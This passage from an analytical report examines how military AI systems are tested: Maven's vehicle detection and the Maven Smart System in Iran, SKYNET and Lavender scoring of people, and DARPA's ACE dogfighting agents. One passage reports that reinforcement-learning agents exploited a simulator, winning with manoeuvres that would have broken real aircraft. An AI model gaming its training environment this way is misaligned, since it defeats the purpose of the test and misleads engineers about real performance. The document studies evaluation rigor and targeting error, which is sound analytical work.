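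The corps had a stake in the system, which it had refined through its Scarlet Dragon exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes these exercises, drawing on interviews with soldiers and contractors. They began with basic simulations, ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets, and served as operational tests within a 90-day development cycle. Soldiers once noticed that changing weather had degraded an algorithm, and they worked with the developers to improve it. Because the corps had invested so much in the software, it had little reason to understate its accuracy, which makes the 60% somewhat more believable.

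The published accounts omit most of what a test report would contain: the number and type of objects, the share of pictures with snow, the time each analyst had, the software version, the source of the ground truth, and whether false alarms counted against the score. The missing sample size is probably the least serious of these gaps, because even if the people and the program had each examined only 50 independent objects, the 24-point difference would have a margin of error of about 17 points, and the people would still be ahead.

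This comparison would not show whether Maven is useful, even if it were perfectly documented. Manson said that the project's staff had struggled to compare algorithms with people, partly because they had no human baseline and partly because an algorithm can search far more territory. Suppose 1,000 vehicles are spread evenly over a region and analysts have time to examine a tenth of the pictures. If they found 84% of the vehicles in those pictures, they would find 84, while a program that examined every picture and found 60% would find 600. The program would also produce false alarms, and if there were tens of thousands, the analysts would have no time to pick out the 600 real vehicles. A better test would give two groups of analysts the same pictures, give only one group the program, and compare how many vehicles each group found in a day.

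### A missile detector that was sure of itself

In December 2021 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021), Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a different weakness in an experimental Air Force target recogniser, which had recently been tested outside these exercises. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* gives the fullest account. The recogniser first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

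The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed, although Defense One called the change a subtle tweak. Any of the three could have caused the fall. Simpson did not name the program or give the number of images, and his "maybe" suggests he was giving a rough figure from memory.

Simpson was more worried about the program's confidence, which stayed at 90%, and he called the program "confidently wrong". Most classifiers give each answer a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90% of answers scored 0.9 are correct. Here, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 65 percentage points.

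A unit might plan to send every answer below 80% confidence to an analyst. This would catch many of a well-calibrated detector's errors but could miss most of Simpson's. Developers can adjust confidence scores to match a detector's results on labelled pictures, but an adjustment made with oblique pictures may not work for vertical ones. To adjust the scores for vertical pictures, they would have to label some first, and testing the detector on those would show its low accuracy directly.

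Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on automatic target recognition. His remark is good evidence that high confidence can accompany low accuracy under new conditions, but weak evidence of how often this happens, because people rarely give speeches about tests in which confidence matched accuracy.

### The Maven Smart System in Iran

Maven's detectors now feed a much larger product, the Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, describes it as a software platform from Palantir, a data-analysis company that joined the project after Google withdrew in 2018. The platform puts drone video, satellite pictures, radar data and intercepted signals on one map. A user can select a vehicle that the software has marked, compare the aircraft that could attack it and order the strike. In 2024, Central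 Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, was feeding the platform data from 179 sources.

The platform had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it had roughly 80,000 a year later, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the platform a programme of record, which gives it a regular place in the defence budget.

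The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Defense One (2026), citing military fact sheets and statements, reported more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day, and CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the total at more than 13,000 by 6 April. Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026) reports the same total from General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who said 4,000 of them were "dynamic" targets that forces engaged in real time. The overall total averages about 340 targets a day over 38 days.

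Larger published figures are for processing capacity. GZERO Media (2026), reporting an interview with Manson, writes that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. The strike totals neither confirm nor refute that claim, because a force can process many more targets than it attacks.

Palantir had built Anthropic's language model, Claude, into the platform, and accounts differ on what it did in Iran. The Decoder, summarising the Washington Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on that helped to coordinate other modules and did not recommend targets. Manson said that language models sped up decisions but did not find targets through computer vision. Some of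 the disagreement may arise because people use "Claude" and "Maven" for the same thing. The distinction matters to testers because a wrong target could come from a detector, an old database entry or a faulty summary, and each needs a different test.

All of these figures concern speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that AI tools let his staff sift data in seconds, and he may well be right. But a count of targets struck doesn't show how often forces had identified the target correctly. No public source gives an accuracy figure for the campaign, and the 60% figure from 2024 is for older software used on different images.

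On the first day, an American missile appears to have hit a girls' primary school in Minab, killing more than 170 people. The building had once belonged to the military base next door. Defense One reports that it was fenced off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Even if the building had been recognised perfectly in an image, the target would still have been wrong, because the ground truth in the database was about ten years out of date.

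Whether AI contributed is unsettled. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he calls AI's role unclear and notes that officials blamed human error. Defense One concludes that targeting moved too fast for the checks to keep up. That is plausible but unproven, since a slower staff using the same database might have made the same mistake. Lawfare points to an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people in 2015, before Maven existed.

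Faster targeting leaves less time for checking unless the staff grows too. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps ran its targeting cell with about 20 people, and that Army leaders hoped units would make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 worked at that rate, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Some checks need less time than that. According to The Decoder, targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps. This could flag a suspected school for a person to review.

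### What confirmed alerts leave out

In an instrumented trial, testers know where every vehicle is. Once the software is in service, they usually find out what was there only in places someone checked, and people mostly check where the software has raised an alert. Statisticians call this selective labelling.

Suppose a vehicle detector raises 100 alerts in a week and analysts confirm 90 of them. Its precision is 90%. Its recall is 90/(90 + M), where M is the number of vehicles it missed, and the alerts contain no information about M.

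| Vehicles missed | Vehicles present | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| 90 | 180 | 90% | 50% |
| 810 | 900 | 90% | 10% |

A unit would see the same 90 confirmed alerts in all three cases. It might even see precision rise as recall fell, if the enemy hid most of its vehicles and the detector found only those in plain view.

To estimate M, someone has to look at pictures without alerts. Suppose the week's video also contains 10,000 separate scenes in which the detector marked nothing, and analysts examine 300 of them at random. If three scenes each contain one missed vehicle, the best estimate is 100 misses in all, which puts recall at 47%. The 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so recall could be anywhere from 24% to 81%. Even if analysts found no vehicles in the 300 scenes, the 95% upper limit would be about 100 misses. A busy unit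 will be tempted to skip this work because it is tedious and most of the pictures show empty ground.

Analysts can work more efficiently by examining more of the scenes in which the detector nearly raised an alert, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They should still include some scenes that the detector scored as empty with high confidence, because confident answers can be wrong, as Simpson's program showed.

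The confirmations are also imperfect, because an analyst who sees a box marked "launcher" around a blurred shape may be more likely to see a launcher. Better evidence, such as a later satellite pass or a report from troops on the ground, can take days or weeks to arrive. At the pace of December 2017, the developer could have updated the model several times by then.

Selective labels can also spoil retraining. If developers train the next version only on alerts that analysts have checked, the labelled examples will include many more vehicles of the kind the detector already finds, but none under camouflage netting. If the developers also treat every unmarked area as empty ground, they will train the new version to ignore netting. Its score on checked alerts could rise with each update while it continued to miss the same vehicles. The random sample of scenes without alerts is therefore useful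 for training as well as measurement, provided testers keep part of it out of the training data.

### What a drift alarm can detect

Because ground truth arrives slowly and is incomplete, engineers also monitor the inputs, which are available immediately. A drift detector compares incoming data with a reference sample, usually taken from the training or test data. Engineers choose features to compare, such as brightness, background or the neural network's internal activations, and the detector calculates how far their distribution has moved from the reference sample. It raises an alarm when that distance passes a threshold.

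In an invented example, engineers sort pictures by background and compare two detectors.

| Background | Reference sample | New theatre | Accuracy of detector A | Accuracy of detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand | 80% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Scrub | 15% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Forest | 5% | 70% | 90% | 20% |

One common measure, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

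½ × (|0.10 − 0.80| + |0.20 − 0.15| + |0.70 − 0.05|) = 0.70.

The distance is 0.70 for both detectors because it depends only on the pictures. But detector A's accuracy stays at 90% in the new theatre, while detector B's falls from 86.5% to 41%. The gap between test and service is B − A = Σ(q − p)s, where s is the score on each case. The drift detector estimates q − p but not s. If accuracy on each background stays the same, a distance of 0.70 means the loss cannot exceed 70 percentage points, but that range is too wide to help a commander decide whether to switch the system off.

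Small changes can be more harmful than large ones. A net over a tank alters only a few pixels in an image of a whole valley, so the background and brightness may hardly change even if the detector misses the tank. If a military building becomes a school but looks the same, the correct label changes, but a monitor that compares images may detect no difference. Conversely, a monitor that tests for any statistically significant difference will, with enough video, raise alarms over changes too small to matter. The National Academies committee described detecting gradual shifts as a major challenge.

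Engineers sometimes use a detector's average confidence to estimate its accuracy. For Simpson's program, this would have given an estimate of 90% when the true figure was about 25%.

Testers can at least check whether a monitor responds to known failures. The committee suggested making a model fail on purpose, through a simulated attack, to see whether the monitor raises an alert. Testers could also use recorded video from a theatre where the detector is known to perform badly. A monitor would not be worth fielding if it raised no alert when software trained on desert images received pictures of Philippine jungle.

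When an alarm sounds, the useful response is to label every vehicle in a fresh sample of pictures from the new theatre, including those the software missed. With 100 independent vehicles, testers could estimate a recall of about 60% to within 10 percentage points. That would be precise enough to distinguish the 70% reported for Afghanistan from the 30% reported for the Philippines. Analysts could do the labelling before anyone retrained the model.

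## Scoring people when few true cases are known: SKYNET and Lavender

Ground truth is harder to establish for programs that score people than for programs that label vehicles. An analyst who doubts one of Maven's labels can usually tell from the picture whether it shows a tank, but nobody can tell from a phone record alone whether the phone's owner carries messages for al-Qaeda. The people these programs search for are also so rare that testers may have only a handful of confirmed examples. The public knows of two such programs. A leak revealed SKYNET, a U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) program that scored phones in Pakistan. Journalists reported, based on interviews, that Lavender marked people in Gaza for the Israeli army.

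### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the slides that appear in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). They date from June 2012 and describe a search for couriers who served al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The program used metadata, which records where a phone has been and which numbers it contacts, but not what anyone says. NSA analysts scored about 55 million "selectors" (identifiers such as phone numbers) that had appeared in Pakistan and nowhere else except Afghanistan.

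The program compared phones on 80 features. The Intercept's news story published with the slides (2015) lists some of the behaviour that interested the agency, including trips from Peshawar to Lahore and back, overnight journeys, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, and using a phone only to receive calls.

The analysts had only seven known courier phones, each identified by a phone number and a SIM card. To test the program, they trained it on six of these phones and compared the seventh's score with the scores of 100,000 phones picked at random. They did this seven times, leaving out a different courier phone each time. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a courier. This caused little error, because even if 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, a random 100,000 would include about two of them.

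The first version averaged the couriers' features and scored other phones by how close they came to that average. In early tests its equal error rate was 10 to 20%, meaning that at one setting it missed that share of couriers and flagged the same share of innocent phones. The same program did much worse when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones seen in Pakistan and never outside the two countries, a group more like the phones it would have to search.

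The analysts then tried a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. They also added training examples by collecting phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier". The results are clearest in the copy of the slides from the ACLU, an American civil liberties group. A "tasked" phone is one the agency already had under surveillance.

| Method | Training examples | False alarm rate with half the couriers missed | Tasked phones in the top 500 |
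|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 50% | 0.64 expected |
| Distance from average | Known couriers | 20% | Not given |
| Random forest | Known couriers | 0.18% | 5 |
| Random forest | Known couriers and phones from reports | 0.008% | 21 |

### False alarms in a whole country

A false alarm rate of 0.18% sounds tiny, but the program had to score a whole country's phones:

0.0018 × 55,000,000 = 99,000 false alarms

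0.00008 × 55,000,000 = 4,400 false alarms

Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) gives the first figure as 99,000 people, but the figure counts phones, and one person can own several.

As in the earlier missile launcher example, the share of alerts that are genuine depends on how rare the targets are, and the test could not show that. The table below assumes that the program finds half of the couriers.

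| Couriers among 55 million phones | Couriers found | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

Even with the lower false alarm rate, half the alerts would be genuine only if about 8,800 of the phones belonged to couriers, and al-Qaeda's leaders are unlikely to have employed that many. If there were 100 couriers, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1.1 million for half the alerts to be genuine. The test was too small to measure such a low rate. By the rule used for trials without a failure, the analysts would need to test about 3.3 million random phones without a false alarm to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate was that low.

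The 0.008% figure is imprecise because it is based on only eight phones out of 100,000. The 95% interval for a count of eight is about 3.5 to 15.8, which would mean between 1,900 and 8,700 false alarms in the full search.

Critics of mass surveillance have made this base-rate argument for years. In *Data Mining for Terrorists*, the security specialist Schneier imagined a system that searched a trillion events a year for 10 real plots and raised a false alarm on 1% of the innocent events. The system would produce a billion false alarms for every real plot, leaving police with 27 million leads to investigate each day. Munk (2017), in *100,000 false positives for every real terrorist*, reviewed the scientific literature on such programs and reached a similarly negative conclusion.

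A program with poor precision can still narrow a search. Schneier's conclusion that the rarity of plots makes even accurate systems useless is therefore right for his example but too strong as a general rule. If there were 100 couriers, SKYNET's list of about 4,450 phones would include 50 of theirs, making couriers roughly 6,000 times more common on the list than in the country as a whole. If analysts then applied a second check that kept 90% of couriers and cleared 99% of innocent people, 45 couriers and 44 innocent people would remain.

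The second check helps this much only if it uses different evidence, because an analyst looking at the same travel records would probably suspect the same innocent travellers. Even with an independent check, nearly half of the remaining people would be innocent. That proportion might be acceptable for deciding whose phone to investigate further, but not for deciding whom to kill.

### Were seven couriers enough?

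Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticized the test in an interview with Ars Technica. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes his objection that there were very few known terrorists to train and test the program on. He added that if the agency used the same records for both, its assessment of the program was worthless.

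The slides support Ball's first point better than his second. The analysts held out each courier phone before scoring it, so they met the basic requirement for the couriers. It is less clear whether they used different random phones for training and testing. If they used the same ones for both, the false alarm rate would probably be higher on new phones.

Seven examples would be too few even with a perfect separation. The analysts reported the false alarm rate at the threshold where the program missed half the couriers. With seven couriers, that threshold is close to the middle courier's score. If the seven were a random sample of all couriers, the true recall at that threshold could be anywhere from about 18% to 82%. One courier can also change the results a lot. The slides also report mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by each courier's place in the ranking. It fell from 1/9.9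 to 1/14 when the analysts added phones from reports, even though the false alarm rate improved. A single courier dropping from fifth place to several hundredth would account for the difference.

The seven were almost certainly not a random sample, because they were couriers the agency had found. If it found them through their phones or travel, the test would favour a program that looked for the same signs. A courier who travelled without a phone would not appear among the 55 million records, and one whose phone had been to Dubai would be excluded.

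The seven may not have been independent either. When the analysts grouped phones by all 80 features, the courier groups mostly stayed together. If some of the seven worked for the same network, or one man owned two of the phones, holding out one phone still left a close match in the training data. A better test would hold out a whole network at a time, as testers of image recognition can hold out a whole site.

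Of the phones from intelligence reports, the analysts kept only those with "interesting" travel patterns, so they selected examples of couriers by one of the habits the program was supposed to discover. Some of the seven test phones may also have appeared in those reports. The slides give no sign that the analysts removed them, and if they were left in, the program would have trained on some of its own test cases.

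### The journalist at the top of the list

The analysts ran the program on all 55 million phones. Among the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and regularly met sources connected to armed groups. A journalist with those contacts could easily have travel and calling habits like a courier's.

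The slide gives Zaidan's terrorism watch-list number and labels him a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood. He denied belonging to either. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had known him for more than a decade, called him a first-class journalist. The Intercept found no evidence for the label in the presentation and inferred from the watch-list number that the government had identified Zaidan as a member before SKYNET flagged him.

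If so, checking the program's answer against the watch list would count a probable mistake as a success. The reporter's contact with the people he reported on may have led both the earlier analysts and the program to the same error. Their agreement would then add little evidence that either was right.

The agency's main evidence from the full search has the same weakness. The analysts noted that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones were already tasked, compared with 0.64 expected by chance, and took this as a sign that they were on the right track. The overlap is good evidence that the program found phones like those the agency already watched, but a tasked phone need not belong to a courier. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included alleged members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, as well as members of Pakistan's spy agency and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist".

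The number of tasked phones in the top 500 rose from 5 to 21 after the analysts added phones from intelligence reports to the training data. Some of the 21 may also have been training examples. Because the added phones came from intelligence reports, the agency probably had many of them under surveillance, and a program tends to give high scores to examples it has learned from. The analysts could have checked this by removing every training phone from the ranking and counting again.

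Some of the other 479 phones may have been correct detections, since the search was meant to find unknown couriers. To estimate precision, the agency would have had to investigate a random sample of them using evidence other than phone metadata.

### Did the scores lead to strikes?

The headline of Gorilla Radio's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016), a repost of the Ars Technica article, goes well beyond what the slides show. The slides describe a "cross validation experiment" and "preliminary" findings, and do not mention a strike. A second presentation, also in The Intercept's *SKYNET* documents, lists the courier models among several kinds of analysis and includes a stage called "analytic triage". This suggests that people sorted through the results, but the presentation does not show how carefully they did so or what happened next.

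Popular Science pointed out that the government did not appear to treat every match as a threat. At the time, it put the number of people killed by American drones in Pakistan since 2004 at 3,994, far below the 99,000 false alarms. The comparison shows that the government did not strike every flagged phone, but high scores may still have contributed to some strikes. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014, "we kill people based on metadata", though he was not referring specifically to SKYNET. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about the program.

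Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* takes the most plausible position, that officials probably used metadata analysis as one of several sources and did not let a program like SKYNET choose targets alone. If so, the program's effect on a decision would depend on how much weight people gave its score, and testing the program by itself can't measure that.

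Zaidan later sued the American government, believing that SKYNET had put him on a list of people the government intended to kill. In *Zaidan v. Trump* (2018), a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia called that conclusion "mere speculation" and found that he had no standing to sue. He had not alleged that the United States had attacked anyone on the SKYNET list. The court was deciding whether his complaint contained enough facts to proceed, so it made no finding about how the agency used the scores.

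### Lavender and the army's denial

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender in its war in Gaza. The reporter, Abraham (2024), wrote in *‘Lavender’* that the army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. Democracy Now!, which interviewed him, gave the number as up to 37,000. According to Fortune (2024), +972 also shared its accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage is not fully independent.

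According to an extract in Longreads (2024), officers early in the war had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to examine the raw intelligence or check why the system had marked someone. One source said that people often served as a "rubber stamp", spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. This check could remove women from the list, but not men whom the system had wrongly marked, such as a baker or teacher.

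The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a response to the Guardian, denying that it uses any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the army as saying that the database produces up-to-date information on the military operatives of terrorist organisations.

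The two accounts conflict on whether the software predicts who is a militant. They conflict less on the human check, because officers under pressure can skip an independent examination even when a directive requires it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the army has used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but acknowledges that outsiders can't fully judge the reports without access to the systems.

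The system needs testing even if it is called a database. A recorded link between a person and an armed group can be wrong, and a rule for combining sources can make mistakes just as a learned score can. Testers would want to know how often the entries were correct and which people the rule tended to misclassify.

Testers would also have to test Lavender together with the tools it feeds. The Conversation summarises +972's claim that another system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when people marked by Lavender returned home, often to their families. If, hypothetically, 90% of the names and 90% of the location alerts were correct, and the errors were independent, only 81% of alerts would concern the right kind of person in the right place. A strike on a home because of one wrong name could also kill a whole household.

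### A checked sample and a lower threshold

Suppose an army tests a scoring system by picking 300 of the people it has marked at random and investigating each of them by hand. The investigators confirm that 270 are members of an armed group, or 90%. The numbers are invented, but this is an obvious way to test such a list. The standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1/300) = 1.7 percentage points,

and the 95% interval runs from about 87 to 93%. On a list of 37,000 names, that would mean between roughly 2,600 and 4,800 mistakes.

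As with Maven's confirmed alerts, the 90% measures precision, not recall. It also applies only to the list as it stood on the day of sampling. Most scoring systems put a person on the list when their score exceeds a threshold, and a commander who wants more targets can quickly lower it. In this example, the army tested the system at a threshold of 0.9.

| Score | People | Members | Precision if the threshold is at the bottom of this band |
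|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 75% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 50% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.8 doubles the length of the list but increases the number of people wrongly on it from 1,000 to 5,000. Lowering it to 0.7 increases that number to 20,000. The original interval of 87 to 93% was correct only for the first list.

Keeping the threshold fixed does not guarantee the same precision either, because members may be rarer where the army uses the system next. If the army tested the system in a district where one adult in 10 was a member, then used it where one in 100 was, precision would fall from 90% to 45% even with the same recall and false alarm rate. War could easily lower precision further, because people who flee their homes, share phones and change their routines may start to resemble the people the system was built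 to find.

An army can guard against the first problem by treating the threshold as part of the tested system, so that nobody can lower it without another test. The new test can be small if it focuses on the people the change would add. A random sample of 100 people with scores between 0.8 and 0.9 would show a precision of 60%, give or take 10 points, which is enough to see that they differ from those already on the list. For a new district, the army would need a new sample of the people marked there.

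### When the analysts' labels are wrong

All these calculations assume that the investigators are right about the 300 people. Suppose instead that analysts loosely label drivers and clerks who work for the armed group's civilian offices as "members" in the training data, and the system learns to mark such people. When the same analysts later check the 300 names, they confirm 270, but 54 of those are drivers and clerks. The system is then right in only 216 cases, or 72%, by the definition the army is supposed to apply. The interval of 87 to 93% measured how often the system agreed with the analysts.

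The error can grow if the army retrains the system on names that officers have approved. An officer who glances at 100 names and approves 99 creates 99 "confirmed" examples, whether or not the system was right about those people. A later version trained on these examples may match officers' decisions even more often, so its measured accuracy would rise without the system getting better at marking the right people.

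To find this kind of error, an army needs a written definition of the target and checkers who use evidence that neither the system nor the original analysts relied on. The checkers should not see the score, and their files should cover both marked and unmarked people so that they can't assume everyone is a suspect. Having two analysts check each file separately would catch careless mistakes, but not errors caused by a loose definition they both learned in the same office.

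The definition of a true case also has to match the decision being made. Just Security argues that belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target, because the law also considers what the person does. Even a program that identified every courier perfectly would therefore not establish whether any of them was a lawful target.

The checkers will not be able to settle every case. If they confirm 240 of the 300, reject 30 and can't decide about the other 30, precision in the sample is between 80 and 90%, depending on how many of the undecided cases are true. Dropping those cases would give 89%, near the top of that range. In American drone strikes the undecided group appears to have been much larger. Just Security refers to records in which officials classified the vast majority of the people killed as "unknown".

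## From simulation to live trials: the X-62A aircraft and the Navy's drone boats

Software that steers a vehicle is easier to evaluate than software that scores people, because a tester can tell whether two boats have collided but may not be able to tell whether a phone belongs to a courier. It is harder to test often, though, because every live trial needs a range, fuel and a crew, and a serious mistake can kill someone. Developers therefore do most of their testing in simulation and run only a small number of trials on the real vehicle. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE), which began in 2019, moved AI software from simulated dogfights to real ones in this way. The U.S. Navy's exercises with autonomous boats in 2025 went less smoothly.

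### Five wins against one pilot

In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the competition in simulated dogfights (close-range battles between fighter aircraft) that DARPA held before it put ACE's software into an aircraft. Their employer, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), built a simulator around an open-source model of how aircraft fly. Eight teams then wrote agents, programs that choose an aircraft's actions from moment to moment.

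APL also wrote opponents for the teams to practise against before the first event. The simplest, called Zombie, flew straight and level like a cruise missile. The most advanced was trained by reinforcement learning against earlier copies of itself. Because the teams could practise against these opponents beforehand, beating one was weaker evidence than beating another team's agent. The Pentagon's manual separates its ordinary test set from the independent one for the same reason.

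In August 2020 an agent from Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin's agent in the final by 16 kills to 4. It then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who wore a virtual reality headset. By the rule for an unbroken run, five wins show only that the agent's chance of beating this pilot in this simulator was at least 55%, at 95% confidence. Banger survived longest in the fifth fight, after he began manoeuvring more aggressively, so he may still have been learning about his opponent when the match ended. In fifty fights he might have found a weakness, as the Marines did with the Squad X robot.

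DeMay and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had some unrealistic advantages, such as "perfect state information". The agents did not have to find the enemy or estimate its speed from noisy radar data. Heron's agent won mainly with quick, accurate gun attacks from the front, which depend on such precise information. These attacks also risk a head-on collision, which injures no one in a simulator.

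### Twenty-one flights of a changing system

DARPA had planned to try the agents on small drones next but skipped that step when it gained access to the X-62A. This two-seat F-16, also known as VISTA, can imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), agents from four developers flew it over several days in December 2022, with a safety pilot on board. The agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons. The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but said there were some differences from the simulated results.

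The team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to a Pentagon update quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). Over those flights it changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to the Air Force's announcement (Kohler, 2024), or an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight.

In September 2023 an AI agent flew the X-62A in a dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. The agent flew defensively first, then attacked, then met the other aircraft nose to nose. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from collision. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 flights before the dogfights, but the Pentagon's dates for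 the flights include September, the month of the dogfight.

Officials kept the score secret. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 the aircraft had made about two dozen similar flights since the first dogfight, and that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots. Without knowing the number of fights, the starting positions and the rules, outsiders can't tell how significant those wins are.

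The safety record is more public. Kohler writes that the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the AI during the dogfights. Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the pilots on the earlier flights never had to take control either. If all 21 flights passed without an intervention, the 95% upper limit on the chance of one per flight is

1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 13%.

Even this modest claim assumes that the same system flew every time, but several developers' agents took part. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that engineers loaded new software while the aircraft waited to take off and switched between versions in the air. If the final version flew on only three of the flights, the upper limit based on those flights alone would be 63%.

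The aircraft also had an automatic safeguard. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. A flight could therefore include several disconnections without a pilot touching the switch. Testers would learn more from a count of the trips than from the pilots' clean record, especially if they sorted the trips by limit and software version. An agent that repeatedly approaches the same limit has a specific fault engineers can look for.

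Bill Gray, the chief test pilot, said that because of the trips, each test was no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying, and the flights are good evidence for this. Hefron told Defense One that the flights were meant to show that the team could test AI agents safely, and they did. They give much less evidence about a drone that fights with neither a pilot nor the X-62A's safety system on board.

### What the simulator left out

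Hefron said the agents learned to dogfight through "billions" of simulations. A billion fights of one minute each would take about 1,900 years to fly. A simulator can also start a fight from any position, repeat it exactly and continue after an aircraft crashes. It is therefore the only practical place to train such an agent or to look for its rarer failures.

But a program that learns by trial and error will exploit anything the simulator permits. Early versions of the simulation did not penalise manoeuvres that would overload the airframe, and the agents consistently beat human pilots in them. Some of those wins may have depended on turns that would have broken a real aircraft. Engineers added the structural limits before the live fights.

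Other differences appeared only in flight. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, describes an agent that closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot. Pilots suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target, and engineers built the limit into the training. The company says precision and safety improved in the next tests.

Flight also adds turbulence and small delays between a command and the aircraft's response. Suppose a fighter is turning at 15 degrees a second, and its commands take effect a fifth of a second later than the agent allows for. Its nose will be 3 degrees off, which at 3,000 feet puts the gun's aim about 160 feet to one side, roughly three times the length of an F-16. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) includes such delays in its model of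 the X-62A, which combines simple models of the aircraft at different flight conditions, built from flight-test data.

The X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents, according to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot. The flights therefore left much of the earlier objection about perfect information unanswered. In December 2025 a radar manufacturer announced a contract to fit the X-62A with its radar, according to The Aviationist (2026).

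Testers comparing simulated and live results can begin with the aircraft, leaving the agent out. They feed the commands recorded in flight into the simulator and check whether the simulated aircraft follows the same path. If the simulated aircraft turns 90 degrees in five seconds and the real one turned only 84, the model of the aircraft is too agile, or the testers entered the wrong wind or weight. The agent's decisions cannot have caused the difference, because both aircraft received the same commands.

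Next, testers let the agent fly the simulated aircraft from the same starting position as the real one. This comparison is harder to interpret because a small difference in the first turn can lead the agent and its opponent to choose different second turns, and the fight may end with a different winner even if the simulator is fairly accurate. Testers should therefore compare results over many fights, such as the share won, the closest distance between the aircraft and the number of safety trips. They can use matched live and simulated fights to correct a simulated average, as with the drone's forest pictures, but only for starting positions and opponents like those in the live fights.

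### Real aircraft, simulated enemies

Testers can also combine simulation and flight in a single trial. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends "live, virtual, and constructive" testing, terms that describe how much of each participant is real.

| Kind of participant | Who or what is in control | Vehicle | Example from ACE |
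|---|---|---|---|
| Live | A person or the software under test | Real | The X-62A and the F-16 it fought in 2023 |
| Virtual | A real person | Simulated | Banger in his headset |
| Constructive | A computer model | Simulated | APL's Zombie |

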